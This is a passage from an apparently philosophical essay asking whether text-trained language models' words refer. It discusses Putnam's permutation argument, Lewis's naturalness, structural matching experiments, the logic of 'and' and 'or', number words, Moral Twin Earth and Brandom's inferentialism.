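- If no cat is on a mat, cats\* are cherries and mats\* are quarks.

Cherries never sit on quarks, so "A cat\* is on a mat\*" is true in the same situations as "A cat is on a mat". Someone who knew only when the whole sentence would be true couldn't tell whether "cat" referred to cats or to cats\*.

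Putnam didn't believe that reference is this indeterminate. According to PhilPapers' *The Model-Theoretic Argument*, he meant that conclusion as a problem for *metaphysical realists*, who think, roughly, that even a theory that passed every possible test could still be false. But the argument also applies to anyone who thinks that the pattern of a language model's sentences settles what its words refer to.

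### Why symmetry is a separate problem

If we require "heavier than" to refer to the relation of being heavier, the structure does single out the objects. The permutation φ no longer works, because it sends the apple to the grape and the grape to the melon, and the grape isn't heavier than the melon. Of the six ways to assign the names, only the correct one keeps all the sentences about weight true.

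This doesn't work for every structure. Suppose six hues are evenly spaced around a circle, from red through orange, yellow, green and blue to purple, and we know only which hues are next to each other. We can turn the circle by one step, so that "red" refers to orange, "orange" to yellow and so on, and every hue still has the right neighbours. There are six such turns, counting the one that leaves everything in place, and we can also flip the circle over before turning it, which makes twelve mappings. The circle allows all twelve because it is symmetrical, unlike the order of weights. Real colours are less symmetrical. The brightest yellow is lighter than the brightest blue, for instance, so knowing which hues are lighter would exclude many of the twelve.

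Asymmetry in a structure helps single out referents only if we already know which relations in the world the words stand for. Given those relations, a model's network of words may well be asymmetrical enough to fit the world in only one way, as the Underground plan does, and researchers can investigate whether it is. But the permutation argument doesn't need any symmetry, because it changes which relations the words stand for along with which objects.

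Even when we know the relations, matching structure may not single out a referent if there are exact duplicates, such as two identical planets that each have a Paris. If the planets are arranged symmetrically, swapping everything on one with its counterpart on the other leaves every weight, distance and causal relation the same.

### Does reference favour natural kinds?

Lewis agrees that matching structure is not enough to fix reference. On the rule associated with Ramsey and Lewis, words refer to whatever best satisfies the sentences they appear in. This works well as long as some of the words already have referents. But if we apply the rule to every word at once, almost any consistent set of sentences will come out true. If a model learned from its training texts to say that water boils at 40 degrees, that sentence would be true, because some scheme of reference would make all the model's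 sentences true. Its sentences could fail to be true only if they contradicted each other or implied that there were more things than there are. Lewis finds this incredible and concludes that there must be a further constraint on reference.

He prefers the constraint that some things and classes are better suited to be referents because they reflect real similarities in the world. Gold things have more in common than green things do, and green things have more in common than *grue* things, which are green before a certain date and blue after it. The shuffled relation in the fruit example is an even worse candidate, since the only obvious way to describe it is as the relation φ produces from "heavier than". On this view, the correct scheme of reference best balances making the sentences true with choosing natural referents.

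A made-up scoring system shows how this leaves room for error. Suppose a scheme loses ten points for each sentence it makes false and one point for each symbol needed to define its referents in basic terms. One scheme makes only "Water boils at 40 degrees" false and needs 20 symbols, so it loses 30 points. Another makes every sentence true but needs 50 symbols, so it loses 50. The first scheme wins, so the sentence about water is false. Lewis gives no such numbers. He leaves the relative weights vague and accepts that this will make some words slightly indeterminate.

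Putnam would object that this appeal to naturalness is "just more theory". If we add "Words refer to natural kinds" to what we believe, the permutation argument lets us reinterpret "refer" and "natural" along with everything else. Lewis replies that the referents must *be* natural, and it isn't enough for a sentence about naturalness to come out true. A language model trained on every book about reference would write sensibly about natural kinds and causal chains, but those sentences would be as easy to reinterpret as the rest. But if naturalness does constrain reference, it also constrains what a model's words refer to, even if the model has never processed the word "natural".

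Lewis's remedy would make it much easier to argue that a text-only model's words refer, because it requires only that the world contain real kinds. The model would not need a camera or any particular history.

But there are serious objections, several of which Williams discusses. Lewis takes the most natural properties to be those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge. He counts any other property as less natural the longer its definition in those terms is. Nobody can define "cat" or "puddle" this way, and it is far from clear that such definitions exist.

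Even if they do, they may be too long. Suppose everything a community believes could be true in a world with some finite number of things, *n*. We can then let the community's words refer to the numbers from 0 to *n* − 1, and define each predicate by listing the numbers it applies to. "Cat" might apply to 7, 12, 95,310 and many others. The list is gigantic and ugly, but its length depends only on the community's beliefs.

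We can imagine a series of worlds that are like ours from quarks upwards, except that in one of them quarks consist of smaller particles, in the next those consist of smaller particles still, and so on. Each new layer makes the definition of "cat" in basic terms longer, but the list of numbers stays the same. Eventually we reach a world where the definition is longer than the list, so "cat" refers to numbers there, even though people stroke and feed cats exactly as we do. We can't be sure that our own world isn't like that. Williams thinks this result is no better than the indeterminacy Lewis was trying to avoid.

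One can prevent this by counting some larger-scale kinds, such as chemical and biological ones, as fundamentally natural too. Williams accepts that this would work but considers it a serious drawback that it requires a controversial view about the fundamental nature of the world just to explain what words refer to. He does defend Lewis against the charge that naturalness is an arbitrary addition, on the grounds that we prefer simple theories in science, and a theory of what people's words refer to is simpler if it assigns them natural referents.

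Twin Earth poses a more direct problem, because a rule based only on a word's narrow role and the naturalness of the candidates must give "water" the same referent in both twin models. If H₂O and XYZ are equally natural, the word is indeterminate between them in both models. If H₂O is more natural, perhaps because its formula is shorter, "water" refers to H₂O even in the output of the model trained on Twin Earth, whose writers had never encountered H₂O. Neither result fits Putnam's judgement. Lewis can avoid both by adding descriptions such as "abundant on this planet" or "the source of my uses of the word", as he does for people. But then the speaker's location or history, rather than naturalness, accounts for the difference in reference.

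### Comparing models with colours, directions and maps

Naturalness at least suggests which relations in the world to look at. Weight, distance and similarity of colour are much better candidates than a list of pairs of buttons. We can then ask whether the vectors of a model trained on text match the world in these respects. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, distinguishes two kinds of similarity that might be involved. The claim is that the *relations* between vectors are like the relations between things, not that the vector for "dog" is like a dog. For example, the vector for "orange" might be closer to the vector for "red" than to the vector for "blue", just as orange looks more like red than like blue.

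Abdou and colleagues (2021) found evidence of matching structure for colours. According to Piantadosi and Hill, a model trained on text recovered important parts of the geometry of colour space. The researchers provided the colour space and knew which colour each word named. Their comparison could therefore show that the two structures were similar, given the right pairing of words and colours, but not that the structures alone were enough to find the pairing.

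Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave language models a few examples linking words to colours or to directions in a simple grid, then tested whether the models could extend the pattern to other words. Piantadosi and Hill take the models' success as a sign that the models already had the right relations. A compass shows why a few examples can be enough. If we know only that the four directions form a square, we can match their names to four arrows in eight ways (four rotations and four reflections). Telling the model that "north" goes with the upward arrow leaves two ways, since east and west could still be swapped. Telling it that "east" goes with the arrow pointing right leaves one, so a model that knows how the directions are related can work out "south" and "west".

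These examples break the symmetry. They also show which relations matter, because "north" now goes with a position in a grid and not with, say, the order in which someone drew the arrows. A text-only model gets no such help when it learns how "north" relates to "south".

Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, whose work Søgaard also cites, fitted a simple formula, or *probe*, that converts a model's vector for a place name into latitude and longitude, and did the same for dates. The formula for latitude might be 10*a* − 3*b* + 5, where *a* and *b* are numbers in the vector. If the vector for "Oslo" had *a* = 6 and *b* = 5/3, the result would be 60 degrees, which is right. They chose the multipliers using places whose coordinates are known, then tested the formula on other places. A formula this simple can't contain much geography of its own, so if it works, the information must already be in the vectors.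 But the experimenters supplied the coordinates and a large number of correct pairs of names and places.

All these experiments used models that are now several generations old. Newer models may well match colours and maps more closely, but people would still have chosen what to compare the models with.

### Matching without examples

Søgaard describes another kind of experiment, in which researchers extracted dictionaries from separate collections of text in two languages. Early methods needed a few word pairs to start with, such as the numbers from 1 to 50 or a few dozen loan words, but later methods needed none.

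Suppose that in a model of English, the distance between the vectors for "cat" and "dog" is 2, between "dog" and "plane" 5, and between "cat" and "plane" 6. In a model of French, the distance between "chat" and "chien" is 2, between "chien" and "avion" 5, and between "chat" and "avion" 6. There are six ways to pair the French words with the English ones, but only the correct one preserves the distances. If all the distances had been 5, all six pairings would have preserved them.

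Real vocabularies are too large to check every pairing, and the distances match only roughly. One method trains two networks against each other. The *generator* moves the French vectors into the English space, and the *discriminator* learns to distinguish the moved vectors from real English ones. The generator then changes how it moves them so that the discriminator makes more mistakes. Training continues until the discriminator can't tell the two sets apart. If both sets have the same lopsided shape, "chien" should then be close to "dog".

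In 2025 Jha and colleagues extended this idea to *embeddings*, vectors that represent whole pieces of text. Their method translates embeddings from one model's space into another's without any paired examples. Other researchers have matched language models with models trained on images. According to Søgaard, this needed very little supervision, even though the two kinds of model differed in design, task and data. He is more cautious about similar work with brain scans, and says poor performance measures have weakened some of those studies.

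These results support one part of the role theorist's hope, that the structure models learn from text isn't so symmetrical that it could fit in many different ways. But matching French to English only matches words to other words. The researchers also provided both spaces, each with its own measure of distance, so nobody had to find out which relations to compare.

### Weak and strong reference

Søgaard thinks such matches give models a kind of reference. He calls it *weak* when the words relate to some representation of the world, such as the vectors of an image model, and *strong* when they relate to the world itself. He argues that language models must have learned more than syntax or inferential relations, because they made it possible to extract dictionaries without examples, which syntax or inferential relations alone would not have done.

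A role theorist should reject the first step. If "chien" and "dog" have similar inferential roles, then two models that have learned only roles will have similar structures, and it should be possible to match them. Sellars's example of "cheval" and "horse" suggests that inferential roles can explain translation. But a bilingual dictionary can be completely accurate without showing what its words refer to. Matches with image models are better evidence for Søgaard's view, because image vectors depend on what was in front of a camera.

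Søgaard also replies to Newman. He says we can't make up a relation between vectors in a language model, because the measure of distance is fixed. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. He adds that models match the world only as *homomorphisms*, mappings that preserve relations but may send several items to the same one. What he calls a world model also, by definition, contains relations that people can interpret.

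The fixed measure meets Newman's objection when both sides have one, as when a language model is compared with an image model, so it is a good defence of weak reference. It is less help with strong reference. In the example of the buttons, the relation between the phrases was fixed too, but we made up the relation between the buttons, and measuring the cosine between two vectors doesn't prevent that. Switching to homomorphisms doesn't help either, because every one-to-one match is also a homomorphism, so the looser standard can't leave fewer candidates. Requiring interpretable relations would exclude the buttons, but only because people already know what relations such as distance in space are. That is close to Newman's own conclusion that we must know some relation independently of structure.

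### Does the model use the match?

The philosopher Nicholas Shea has proposed a different way to exclude useless matches. As Søgaard reports it, a match between relation *A* among representations and relation *B* among things in the world is *exploitable* if the system responds systematically to *A* and if *B* is significant for the system. For example, a hiker might measure the distance between two marks on a map to decide whether she can reach a hut before dark. The distance on the map (*A*) affects her decision, and the distance on the ground (*B*) matters to her because she has to walk it. One could also match the marks with grains of sand in her boot, but that match isn't exploitable because no relation between the grains is relevant to reaching the hut.

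Shea also holds that a match gives representations content only if it directly explains how the system performs its task. The hiker reaches the hut in time because the map matches the ground, so that match meets the requirement.

Søgaard thinks language models meet both conditions. There is evidence that they use relations between vectors to draw inferences, for example by adding and subtracting vectors. Suppose the vector for "France" is (2, 1), for "Paris" (2, 4) and for "Poland" (5, 1). Adding (0, 3) to the vector for "France" gives the vector for "Paris". Adding it to the vector for "Poland" gives (5, 4), and if that is the vector for "Warsaw", the model can use the same step to find both capitals. Søgaard also cites studies in which models performed better the more closely their vectors matched those for other languages or the contents of a database of facts.

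There is fairly strong evidence that models use the relations between their vectors, but it is harder to show that the match between those relations and the *world* explains the models' success. More and better training data could produce both a closer match and better performance. Researchers could alter the vectors to see whether performance falls, but any change that spoiled their match with the map of Europe would probably also spoil their match with what people write about Europe. For a model whose task is to predict text, the match with the writing may be enough to explain its success.

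Frances Egan has raised a general worry of this kind about Shea's theory, which Søgaard also reports. One could explain a system's success using many different correlations, and choosing the most direct one seems to depend on which explanation we find simplest or most useful. It would be odd if our preference for an explanation determined what the system's states are about. Egan would rather appeal to *proper functions*, or what something is supposed to do.

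Twin models have identical vectors, so they have the same distances between words and the same steps from countries to capitals. If the vector for "water" is related to the vectors for "ice" and "salt" as H₂O is related to ice and salt on Earth, then it is also related to them as XYZ is to their counterparts on Twin Earth. Comparing the models with images won't distinguish them either, since the two liquids look the same. In Søgaard's terms, "water" has the same weak reference in both models, and structure doesn't give it a different strong reference in each.

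Shea's conditions might distinguish the twins, because they depend on what matters to a system and what explains its success. When someone puts out a fire by following a model's advice, the liquid that puts it out is H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth. But the structure is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from which liquid people use or were writing about.

Søgaard himself prefers a mixed view, on which a model's inner structure naturally fixes some concepts, such as those of colours, while proper names depend more on a chain of communication between speakers. Place names show why the chain might be needed even when the structural match is excellent. If twin models learn from the texts of two identical planets, a probe will convert both models' vectors for "Paris" into 49 degrees north and 2 degrees east, but nothing in the vectors or the probe's formula determines which planet's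 equator the 49 degrees are measured from.

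## Words for logic, number and morals

The strongest cases for inferential-role theories are words for things nobody can point at, including words for logic and number, and perhaps "right" and "wrong". If people on Twin Earth use "and" in all the same inferences as people on Earth, it is hard to see how the word could stand for something different there. "Paris" is a harder case, because nothing inside twin models determines which planet's Paris they are writing about.

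### How the rules for "and" fix its truth table

"And" was the standard example for Peacocke's rule, which requires a word's basic inferences to preserve truth. Its *introduction* rule takes us from "It's cold" and "It's wet" to "It's cold and it's wet", so the whole sentence must be true if both parts are. Its *elimination* rule takes us from the whole sentence to either part, so the whole must be false if either part is. If every sentence is either true or false, there are four combinations of weather and 2⁴ = 16 ways to assign true or false to them, and the rules allow only one. Baldwin and Brîncuş (2026) call such rules *categorical* in *Categoricity for an inferential ω-logic and in Lω₁,ω*. The argument doesn't depend on any liquid or city, so if twin models follow these rules, "and" stands for the same thing in both. The permutation argument doesn't affect "and" either, because shuffling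 melons and apples doesn't change any sentence's truth value.

### Carnap's problem with "or" and "not"

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap showed in 1943 that the usual rules for "or" and "not" don't work as well. We can infer "A or B" from A, and also from B. From "A or B", we can infer anything that follows both from A and from B.

Suppose a detective's evidence shows that either the butler or the gardener stole a ring, because only they had keys, but doesn't show which. Suppose we also call a sentence "true" if it follows from the evidence and "false" if it doesn't.

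| Sentence | Follows from the evidence? | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| The butler did it | No | False |
| The butler didn't do it | No | False |
| The gardener did it | No | False |
| The butler did it or the gardener did it | Yes | True |

The last sentence counts as true although both its parts count as false. "The butler did it" and its negation also both count as false. Yet no valid inference leads from a "true" sentence to a "false" one, because the evidence also establishes whatever follows from what it establishes. For example, "Someone with a key did it" follows from either man's guilt, so it counts as true. "And" still behaves normally, since the evidence establishes "A and B" exactly when it establishes both.

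Bonnay and Westerståhl (2016), in *Compositionality Solves Carnap's Problem*, give the extreme case in which there is no evidence and only logical truths count as true. They also describe a scheme on which every sentence is true, so no inference can lead to a falsehood. The same problem arises for a language model. We could count its sentences as true if they follow from some reliable encyclopedia, and its inferences with "or" would fit this way of counting as well as they fit real truth and falsehood.

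One repair is to add rules for denying sentences. According to *A Meta-Logic of Inference Rules* (2014), Carnap suggested rules for refutation to exclude the scheme on which everything is true. Other logicians treat denial as an act on a par with assertion. This allows a rule against asserting "A or B" while denying both A and B, the combination that the detective scheme would require.

Another repair, which also goes back to Carnap, allows an inference to have several conclusions, at least one of which must be true if the premises are. From "A or B" we can then infer the pair A, B. The detective scheme makes "A or B" true and both conclusions false, so it breaks this rule too.

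These repairs work for "or" and "not", but the logician Alonzo Church suspected that Carnap's new rules tacitly relied on meaning. Bonnay and Westerståhl share the suspicion. Understanding that at least one of several conclusions is true seems to require already having the idea of "or", and denial arguably requires the idea of "not".

Bonnay and Westerståhl prefer to keep the ordinary rules and add *compositionality*, the general principle that the value of a whole sentence depends only on the values of its parts and how they are combined. If the only values are true and false, this excludes the detective scheme, where "or" makes a true sentence out of two false ones. By compositionality, "The butler did it or the butler did it" would also have to be true, but it implies "The butler did it", which is false. Compositionality doesn't exclude the scheme on which everything is true, so they also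 require that at least one sentence be false.

Bonnay and Westerståhl defend compositionality on the grounds that it best explains how people can learn a language with endlessly many sentences. That is a good reason to accept it, and it isn't specific to people. But compositionality isn't a rule of inference, so inferential role alone doesn't fix the meanings of "or" and "not". They also assume that sentences have truth values, which critics of language models reject.

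### The circuit that fits the same table

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's objection to Piantadosi and Hill was that an electrical circuit can follow the rules for "and" without meaning *and*. Their circuit is an *AND gate*, which has two inputs and one output:

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| High voltage | High voltage | High voltage |
| High voltage | Low voltage | Low voltage |
| Low voltage | High voltage | Low voltage |
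| Low voltage | Low voltage | Low voltage |

Suppose a gate's output voltage is high when both inputs are high, and low otherwise. If high voltage means "true" and low voltage means "false", the gate has the truth table for "and". But nothing in the gate requires that reading. If low voltage means "true" and high voltage means "false", the same gate has the truth table for "or", because its output is low whenever at least one input is low.

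That is why Hattiangadi and Schoubye require sentences that can already be true or false, and they think a model has none. A role theorist might try to avoid this requirement by stating the rules in terms of the shapes of sentences, without mentioning truth. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that the model's vectors would then have to represent well-formed sentences, which they also doubt.

An inferentialist can reply that a language model, unlike the gate, draws conclusions. Given "It's cold and it's wet", a model will conclude "It's wet", but given only "It's wet", it won't conclude "It's cold and it's wet". If we swapped true and false throughout, as we did with the gate, the model's "and" would mean *or*, and the model would be concluding "It's wet" from "It's cold or it's wet", which is a bad inference. So the direction of the model's inferences rules out the swapped reading, whereas nothing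 about the gate favours either reading.

This is a good reply, but it assumes that the model's steps are attempts to get from truths to truths. If they are only strings that tend to follow other strings, nothing is wrong with a reading on which they lead from truth to falsehood. So Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right that the rules for "and" can't make a model's sentences true or false. But if something else makes them true or false, such as the model's whole system of inferences or its links to human writers, the rules settle what "and" stands for.

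### Which structure do number words describe?

One reply to the worry that "cat" might refer to cherries is that cats, not cherries, cause people to say "cat". Button and Walsh (2015) observe in *Structure and Categoricity* that it is much less obvious what could connect "27" with the number 27. Nobody has seen or touched the number. If causes don't help determine what number words refer to, people may have little advantage over language models here, and an inferential-role theory looks more attractive.

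The standard theory of the whole numbers is *Peano arithmetic*, a set of axioms for zero, "the next number", addition and multiplication. Logicians often state it in *first-order* logic, in which "every" and "some" apply to numbers but not to sets of numbers. Stated this way, the axioms are also true of systems that contain many things besides the whole numbers.

To see why, introduce a name, *d*, and add to the axioms the statements "*d* is greater than 0", "*d* is greater than 1", "*d* is greater than 2" and so on forever. Any finite selection of these statements can be true together with the axioms. If the largest number in the selection is 1,000, *d* can be 1,001. By the *compactness* theorem for first-order logic, a whole list of statements can be true together if every finite selection from it can. So there is a system that obeys all the axioms and contains a "number" *d* greater than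 every ordinary number. It also contains *d* + 1, *d* − 1 and many other extra "numbers".

The mathematician Richard Dedekind's axioms exclude *d* because they also cover sets. On the *second-order* version of one axiom, a set contains every number if it contains 0 and the next number after each of its members. The set of ordinary numbers meets this condition but doesn't contain *d*, so *d* can't be a number. Dedekind proved that any two systems obeying the second-order axioms have the same structure, meaning we can match their members one to one while preserving zero, "next", addition and multiplication.

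The proof works only if "any set" covers every set of things in the system. On a weaker reading, named after the logician Leon Henkin, it covers only some of them. If the set of ordinary numbers is missing, the system can contain *d* again. Putnam argued that how people use the symbols doesn't determine which reading is right. So we have explained what fixes "number" only by relying on "any set", which is no easier to fix.

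Role theorists have tried to fill this gap with further rules. Baldwin and Brîncuş use a rule that lets us infer that something holds of everything if it holds of 0, 1, 2 and so on. They allow the rule to apply to statements that mention *d*. No ordinary number is *d*, so by the rule nothing is *d*, not even *d* itself, which is a contradiction. So no system with this rule contains an intruder. But the rule needs infinitely many premises, which neither a person nor a computer can check one by one.

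In *Securing Arithmetical Determinacy*, Speitel (2024) proposes rules for the phrase "there are infinitely many". From "There are infinitely many primes" we can infer that there is at least one prime, that there are at least two, and so on. We can also infer that there are infinitely many primes if they form a line with a first member but no last one. Speitel shows that, given some standard assumptions about words like "every" and "some", only one meaning for the phrase makes such inferences valid. We can then add the axiom that no number has infinitely many numbers below it, which excludes *d*.

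A sceptic will object that this explains infinity using an idea from arithmetic, that of things in a line. Speitel accepts that it does, but argues that we don't have to make one idea fully precise before using it to explain another, because the two can become precise together. Whether or not that satisfies the sceptic, each of these inferences has a single premise, so a language model can make them as well as a person can. If they settle which structure people mean, they should also settle which structure a language model means, provided its sentences can be true or false.

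### Which objects are the numbers?

Settling the structure still doesn't tell us which objects the numerals refer to. Benacerraf (1965), in *What Numbers Could Not Be*, imagines two boys, Ernie and Johnny, who learn about sets before they learn about numbers. Their parents then tell them which sets the numbers "really" are. With ∅ for the empty set, and starting from 1 as Benacerraf does, the boys learn this:

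| Number | Ernie | Johnny |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {∅} | {∅} |
| 2 | {∅, {∅}} | {{∅}} |
| 3 | {∅, {∅}, {∅, {∅}}} | {{{∅}}} |

Both boys add, multiply and count correctly, but they disagree about whether 3 is a member of 17. Ernie says it is, because each of his numbers contains all the earlier ones. Johnny says 17 has only one member, 16. When they ask ordinary people who is right, they get blank stares.

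Benacerraf argues that 3 can't be both sets, and that nothing about how people use "3" favours one over the other, so it is neither. In *Breaking the Tie*, Avron and Grabmayr (2023) reply that mathematical practice gives reasons to prefer Ernie's version. Even if they are right about which sets serve mathematicians best, it would be surprising if a child counting three apples were referring to a set of sets.

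Arithmetic doesn't depend on the answer. "7 + 5 = 12" is true on Ernie's version, on Johnny's and on any other version with the same structure, and "7 + 5 = 13" is false on all of them. A language model that writes "7 + 5 = 12" can therefore be right even if "12" doesn't refer to any one object. Intruders such as *d* matter only for statements that the axioms leave open, and the axioms settle simple sums like this one. So the permutation argument does little harm to "12", although it is a serious problem for "melon".

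That changes when numbers are used to count things. Benacerraf distinguishes reciting the numbers, as a patient might while going under anaesthetic, from counting things. A text-only model can count some things, such as the words in a prompt. But whether "There are 12 melons in the crate" is true depends on what "melon" and "crate" refer to, and a grasp of arithmetic doesn't settle that.

### Moral Twin Earth

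Some philosophers think that "right" refers to a natural property, much as "water" refers to H₂O. *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* notes that many of them rely on a causal theory of reference. In *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*, Horgan and Timmons defend an objection to this view, a thought experiment they first published in the early 1990s.

*Conceptual Role Semantics and the Reference of Moral Concepts* (Sinclair 2017) gives a version of Moral Twin Earth in which a property related to an act's consequences usually causes people on Earth to judge it right, while a different property, related to duties, causes that judgment on Moral Twin Earth. Suppose a doctor tells a frightened patient a lie that does more good than harm. A visitor from Earth says, "That was right," and a local says, "That wasn't right." If "right" refers to whatever usually causes its use, both statements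 could be true, and the two speakers would be talking past each other.

That seems wrong, because intuitively they disagree about whether the doctor should have lied. Speakers used "water" in the same role but talked about different things, because the causes of their use differed. The causes differ for "right" too, but the speakers still seem to be talking about the same thing. A natural explanation is that "right" guides action on both planets, since people who judge an act right tend to favour doing it.

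Geirsson, in *Moral Twin Earth, Intuitions, and Kind Terms*, objects that people can genuinely disagree even if their words have different referents. This seems right. If one person says "Let's go to Rome" and another says "Let's go to Oslo", they disagree about where to go, though neither is stating a fact. So the doctor case is better evidence for a shared role in guiding action than for a shared referent.

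### Can a role in action fix what "better" refers to?

Ralph Wedgwood argues in *Conceptual role semantics for moral terms* (2001) that a moral word's role in reasoning about what to do gives it its meaning and determines what it stands for, if it stands for anything. The main rule, as Sinclair sets it out, is that if you accept that one act is, all things considered, a better thing for you to do than another, you are committed to intending to do the first rather than the second, if you do either.

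For "and", we looked for a truth table that made the inferences preserve truth. Wedgwood extends this idea to reasoning that ends in an intention, which he thinks can be correct or mistaken, though not true or false. "Better thing to do" therefore refers to the relation that holds between two acts exactly when it is correct to prefer one to the other. If the rule is the same on both planets, the phrase has the same referent on both, and the visitor and the local are disagreeing about the same subject.

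Schroeter and Schroeter (2003), in *A slim semantics for thin moral terms?*, reply that Wedgwood's rule isn't enough to determine what a moral word refers to. Someone who ranked acts at random and always intended to do the higher-ranked one would seem to be following the rule, yet their ranking wouldn't respond to any feature of the acts. Sinclair agrees that it is implausible for a word to refer to a real property if people can master the word without being sensitive to any such property.

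Wedgwood could say that there are separate reasons to think moral words refer to real properties, and that their role only determines which ones. But then, Sinclair argues, the role alone doesn't settle what a word refers to, because two words could have exactly the same role even if only one referred to a real property. Sinclair concludes that a role theory of moral words leads to *non-cognitivism*, the view that moral judgements are more like desires than beliefs. We can still say that "wrong" applies to whatever is wrong, but saying so doesn't commit us to a real property that the word tracks.

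He says something similar about logic. Following Field, he thinks that philosophers who say "not" refers to a truth table are really describing the role "not" plays in our thinking. If so, "and" and "not" refer only in a thin sense, which makes them less impressive successes for role theories than they seemed.

Sinclair's argument is strong against the claim that a role in action guarantees a referent, but weaker against a more modest version of Wedgwood's view. If there are facts about which preferences are correct, the rule selects a relation, even for people who are bad at detecting it, but no role could create those facts if they didn't exist.

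### Does a model's "wrong" guide what it does?

If moral words get their meaning from a link to motivation, a language model's "wrong" needs such a link too. Sinclair acknowledges that not everyone thinks the link is necessary. Where the link exists, it allows for lapses, since people sometimes do what they think is wrong.

A model trained only to predict text might continue "It would be wrong to keep the wallet, so I" with "handed it in". This connects a moral sentence with one about an action, but it isn't an intention to act. A model that can act has more opportunity to meet the condition. For example, a customer service model might write "Hiding this fee from the customer would be wrong" and then disclose the fee. Its judgement may have led to its choice, or training may have produced separate habits of condemning hidden fees and of disclosing them.

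One could test this by giving the model an argument that some unfamiliar business practice is wrong, without telling it to avoid the practice. If, in many such cases, the model accepts the argument and then chooses differently, its word "wrong" has much of the action-guiding role, though one could still ask whether anything in the model counts as a desire or an intention. If it accepts the arguments but its choices stay the same, it is using "wrong" more like a historian who can explain what a vanished society considered taboo but feels no reluctance to do those things.

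## Inference as a social practice: how Brandom explains reference

Robert Brandom, in *A Social Route from Reasoning to Representing*, holds that all words, not just moral ones, get their meaning from rules that speakers have to obey. Block defines a word's role by what one thinker tends to infer, whereas Brandom defines it by what speakers *ought* to infer and hold one another to inferring. This might help with twin models, because two speakers with exactly the same habits could still be subject to different rules.

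### Commitments and entitlements

Suppose Ana tells her neighbour, "The bridge is closed." According to Brandom, this *commits* her to that claim and to whatever follows from it, such as that nobody can drive across. Her neighbour may now rely on the claim, for example by taking the long way round or telling someone else, and Ana must give a reason if anyone challenges her. If she saw the barrier, she is *entitled* to the claim. If the neighbour has just driven across the bridge, Ana loses her entitlement and ought to take the claim back.

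Brandom compares conversation to a game in which the players keep score of what everyone, including themselves, is committed and entitled to. Understanding a remark means knowing how it changes the score. By this standard, a parrot trained to squawk "That's red" at red things understands no more than a thermostat does. People can also have commitments they haven't noticed. Someone who says that Kant revered Hamann, and that Hamann was known as the Magus of the North, is committed to the claim that Kant revered the Magus of the North.

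Brandom explains truth as what good inferences preserve, whereas we usually explain a good inference as one that never leads from truth to falsehood. He also thinks that when we call someone's claim true, we are endorsing it ourselves rather than describing a relation between the claim and the world. If the neighbour says that Ana *knows* the bridge is closed, he attributes a commitment and an entitlement to her, and he takes on the same commitment.

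### Saying what someone is talking about

Brandom explains reference through the ways people report one another's claims. In one of his examples, a prosecutor says, "The defence attorney believes that a pathological liar is a trustworthy witness." The attorney objects that she believes the man who just testified is trustworthy, and that the prosecutor is the one who thinks he is a liar. A fairer report would be "The defence attorney believes *of* a pathological liar that he is a trustworthy witness." The prosecutor is responsible for the description after "of", and the attorney is responsible for the claim after "that".

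The rule for such reports is that if B accepts the claim *F*(*t*), where *t* is a name or description, and A accepts that *t* = *t*′, then A may say "B claims of *t*′ that it is *F*", whether or not B would accept that *t* = *t*′.

Reports of this kind let people use claims they could not otherwise assess. Suppose a healer says that a drink made from a certain tree's bark prevents malaria. A visitor who knows nothing about the tree can't assess this, but if she learns that the drink contains quinine, she can report that the healer believes of quinine that it prevents malaria, and compare that with what she knows about the drug. Similarly, someone who says "The seventh god has just risen" may be talking about the sun. Brandom thinks this is how people with different beliefs communicate. They infer different things from their words, so their words differ in inferential role, but they can still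 work out what the other person is talking about.

Pronouns work similarly. Whiting (2008), in *Meaning Holism and De Re Ascription*, gives the example of Beryl, who says "Jones lied in court." Someone who has never heard of Jones can reply "He sounds untrustworthy." Whatever substitutions are correct for Beryl's "Jones" are also correct for "he", so if Jones is the mayor, the reply is about the mayor. Linguists call this link *anaphora*. Brandom treats talk of reference as another case of it, as Arai and Tsugawa (2024) note in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* The phrase "the man Beryl referred to as 'Jones'" works like a long pronoun that picks up Beryl's use of the name. On this view, we use "refers" to connect one person's words with another's, not to name a relation between words and things that we could investigate as physicists investigate gravity.

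### Two interpreters on Twin Earth

According to *Inferentialism and Semantic Externalism* (Matsui, 2020), Putnam put the Twin Earth case to Sellars, an inferentialist, in 1973, two years before *The meaning of 'meaning'* appeared. Putnam was commenting on a conference paper by Sellars, who gave a broadly inferentialist reply.

Brandom accepts Putnam's judgement about the Twin Earth case. Gábor Forrai examines Brandom's answer in an essay in Merker's collection *Verstehen nach Heidegger und Brandom* (2009). Brandom says speakers on the two planets have different concepts, although they may be unable to tell. An interpreter who knows some chemistry can take a traveller from Earth to be mistaken when she looks at XYZ and says "That's water", because the rules for her word require her to apply it to H₂O.

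The rule for reports seems to give the right results. Suppose a woman on Earth wrote in 1750, "Water fills the lake." A modern chemist on Earth accepts that water is H₂O, and so reports that she claimed of H₂O that it filled the lake. Her double on Twin Earth wrote the same sentence, and a chemist there, who accepts that water is XYZ, reports that the double claimed this of XYZ.

But suppose the Twin Earth chemist gets hold of the diary from Earth. If he applies the rule to the word "water", he will report that the diary's writer was talking about XYZ. To avoid this mistake, he has to realise that her word "water" isn't the same as his. He can't learn that from the diary alone, because he needs to know where she lived. He can use the rule to get from "water" to "XYZ" once he has treated her word as the same as his, but he can't use it to decide whether the words are the same.

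Whiting makes a similar objection to Brandom's account of communication. To replace "the seventh god" with "the sun", we seem to need to already know what the speaker means by "the seventh god". We might find out from something else she believes, perhaps that the seventh god warms the fields. But then we have to interpret "warms" and "fields", and so on without end.

Perhaps the rules themselves differ between the planets. But Brandom thinks that rules for words come from people treating some uses as correct and others as incorrect, and in 1750 people on both planets would have accepted and rejected uses of "water" in the same way. Forrai asks how the rules could then differ, and finds a solution in Putnam. When people on Earth accept someone's calling the stuff in a glass "water", the stuff is H₂O, so they unknowingly uphold a rule that ties the word to H₂O.

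This is plausible, but it makes the difference in the rules depend on what is in the glass. Whiting argues that Brandom can't easily combine this with an inferential-role theory. If what people mean depends on how things are, whether or not they know it, then it depends on more than the inferences they treat as correct. Brandom could count the liquid as part of the practice, much as Harman counts it as part of a word's role. But then conversation alone doesn't explain why the two words refer to different liquids.

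### The interpreters' own words

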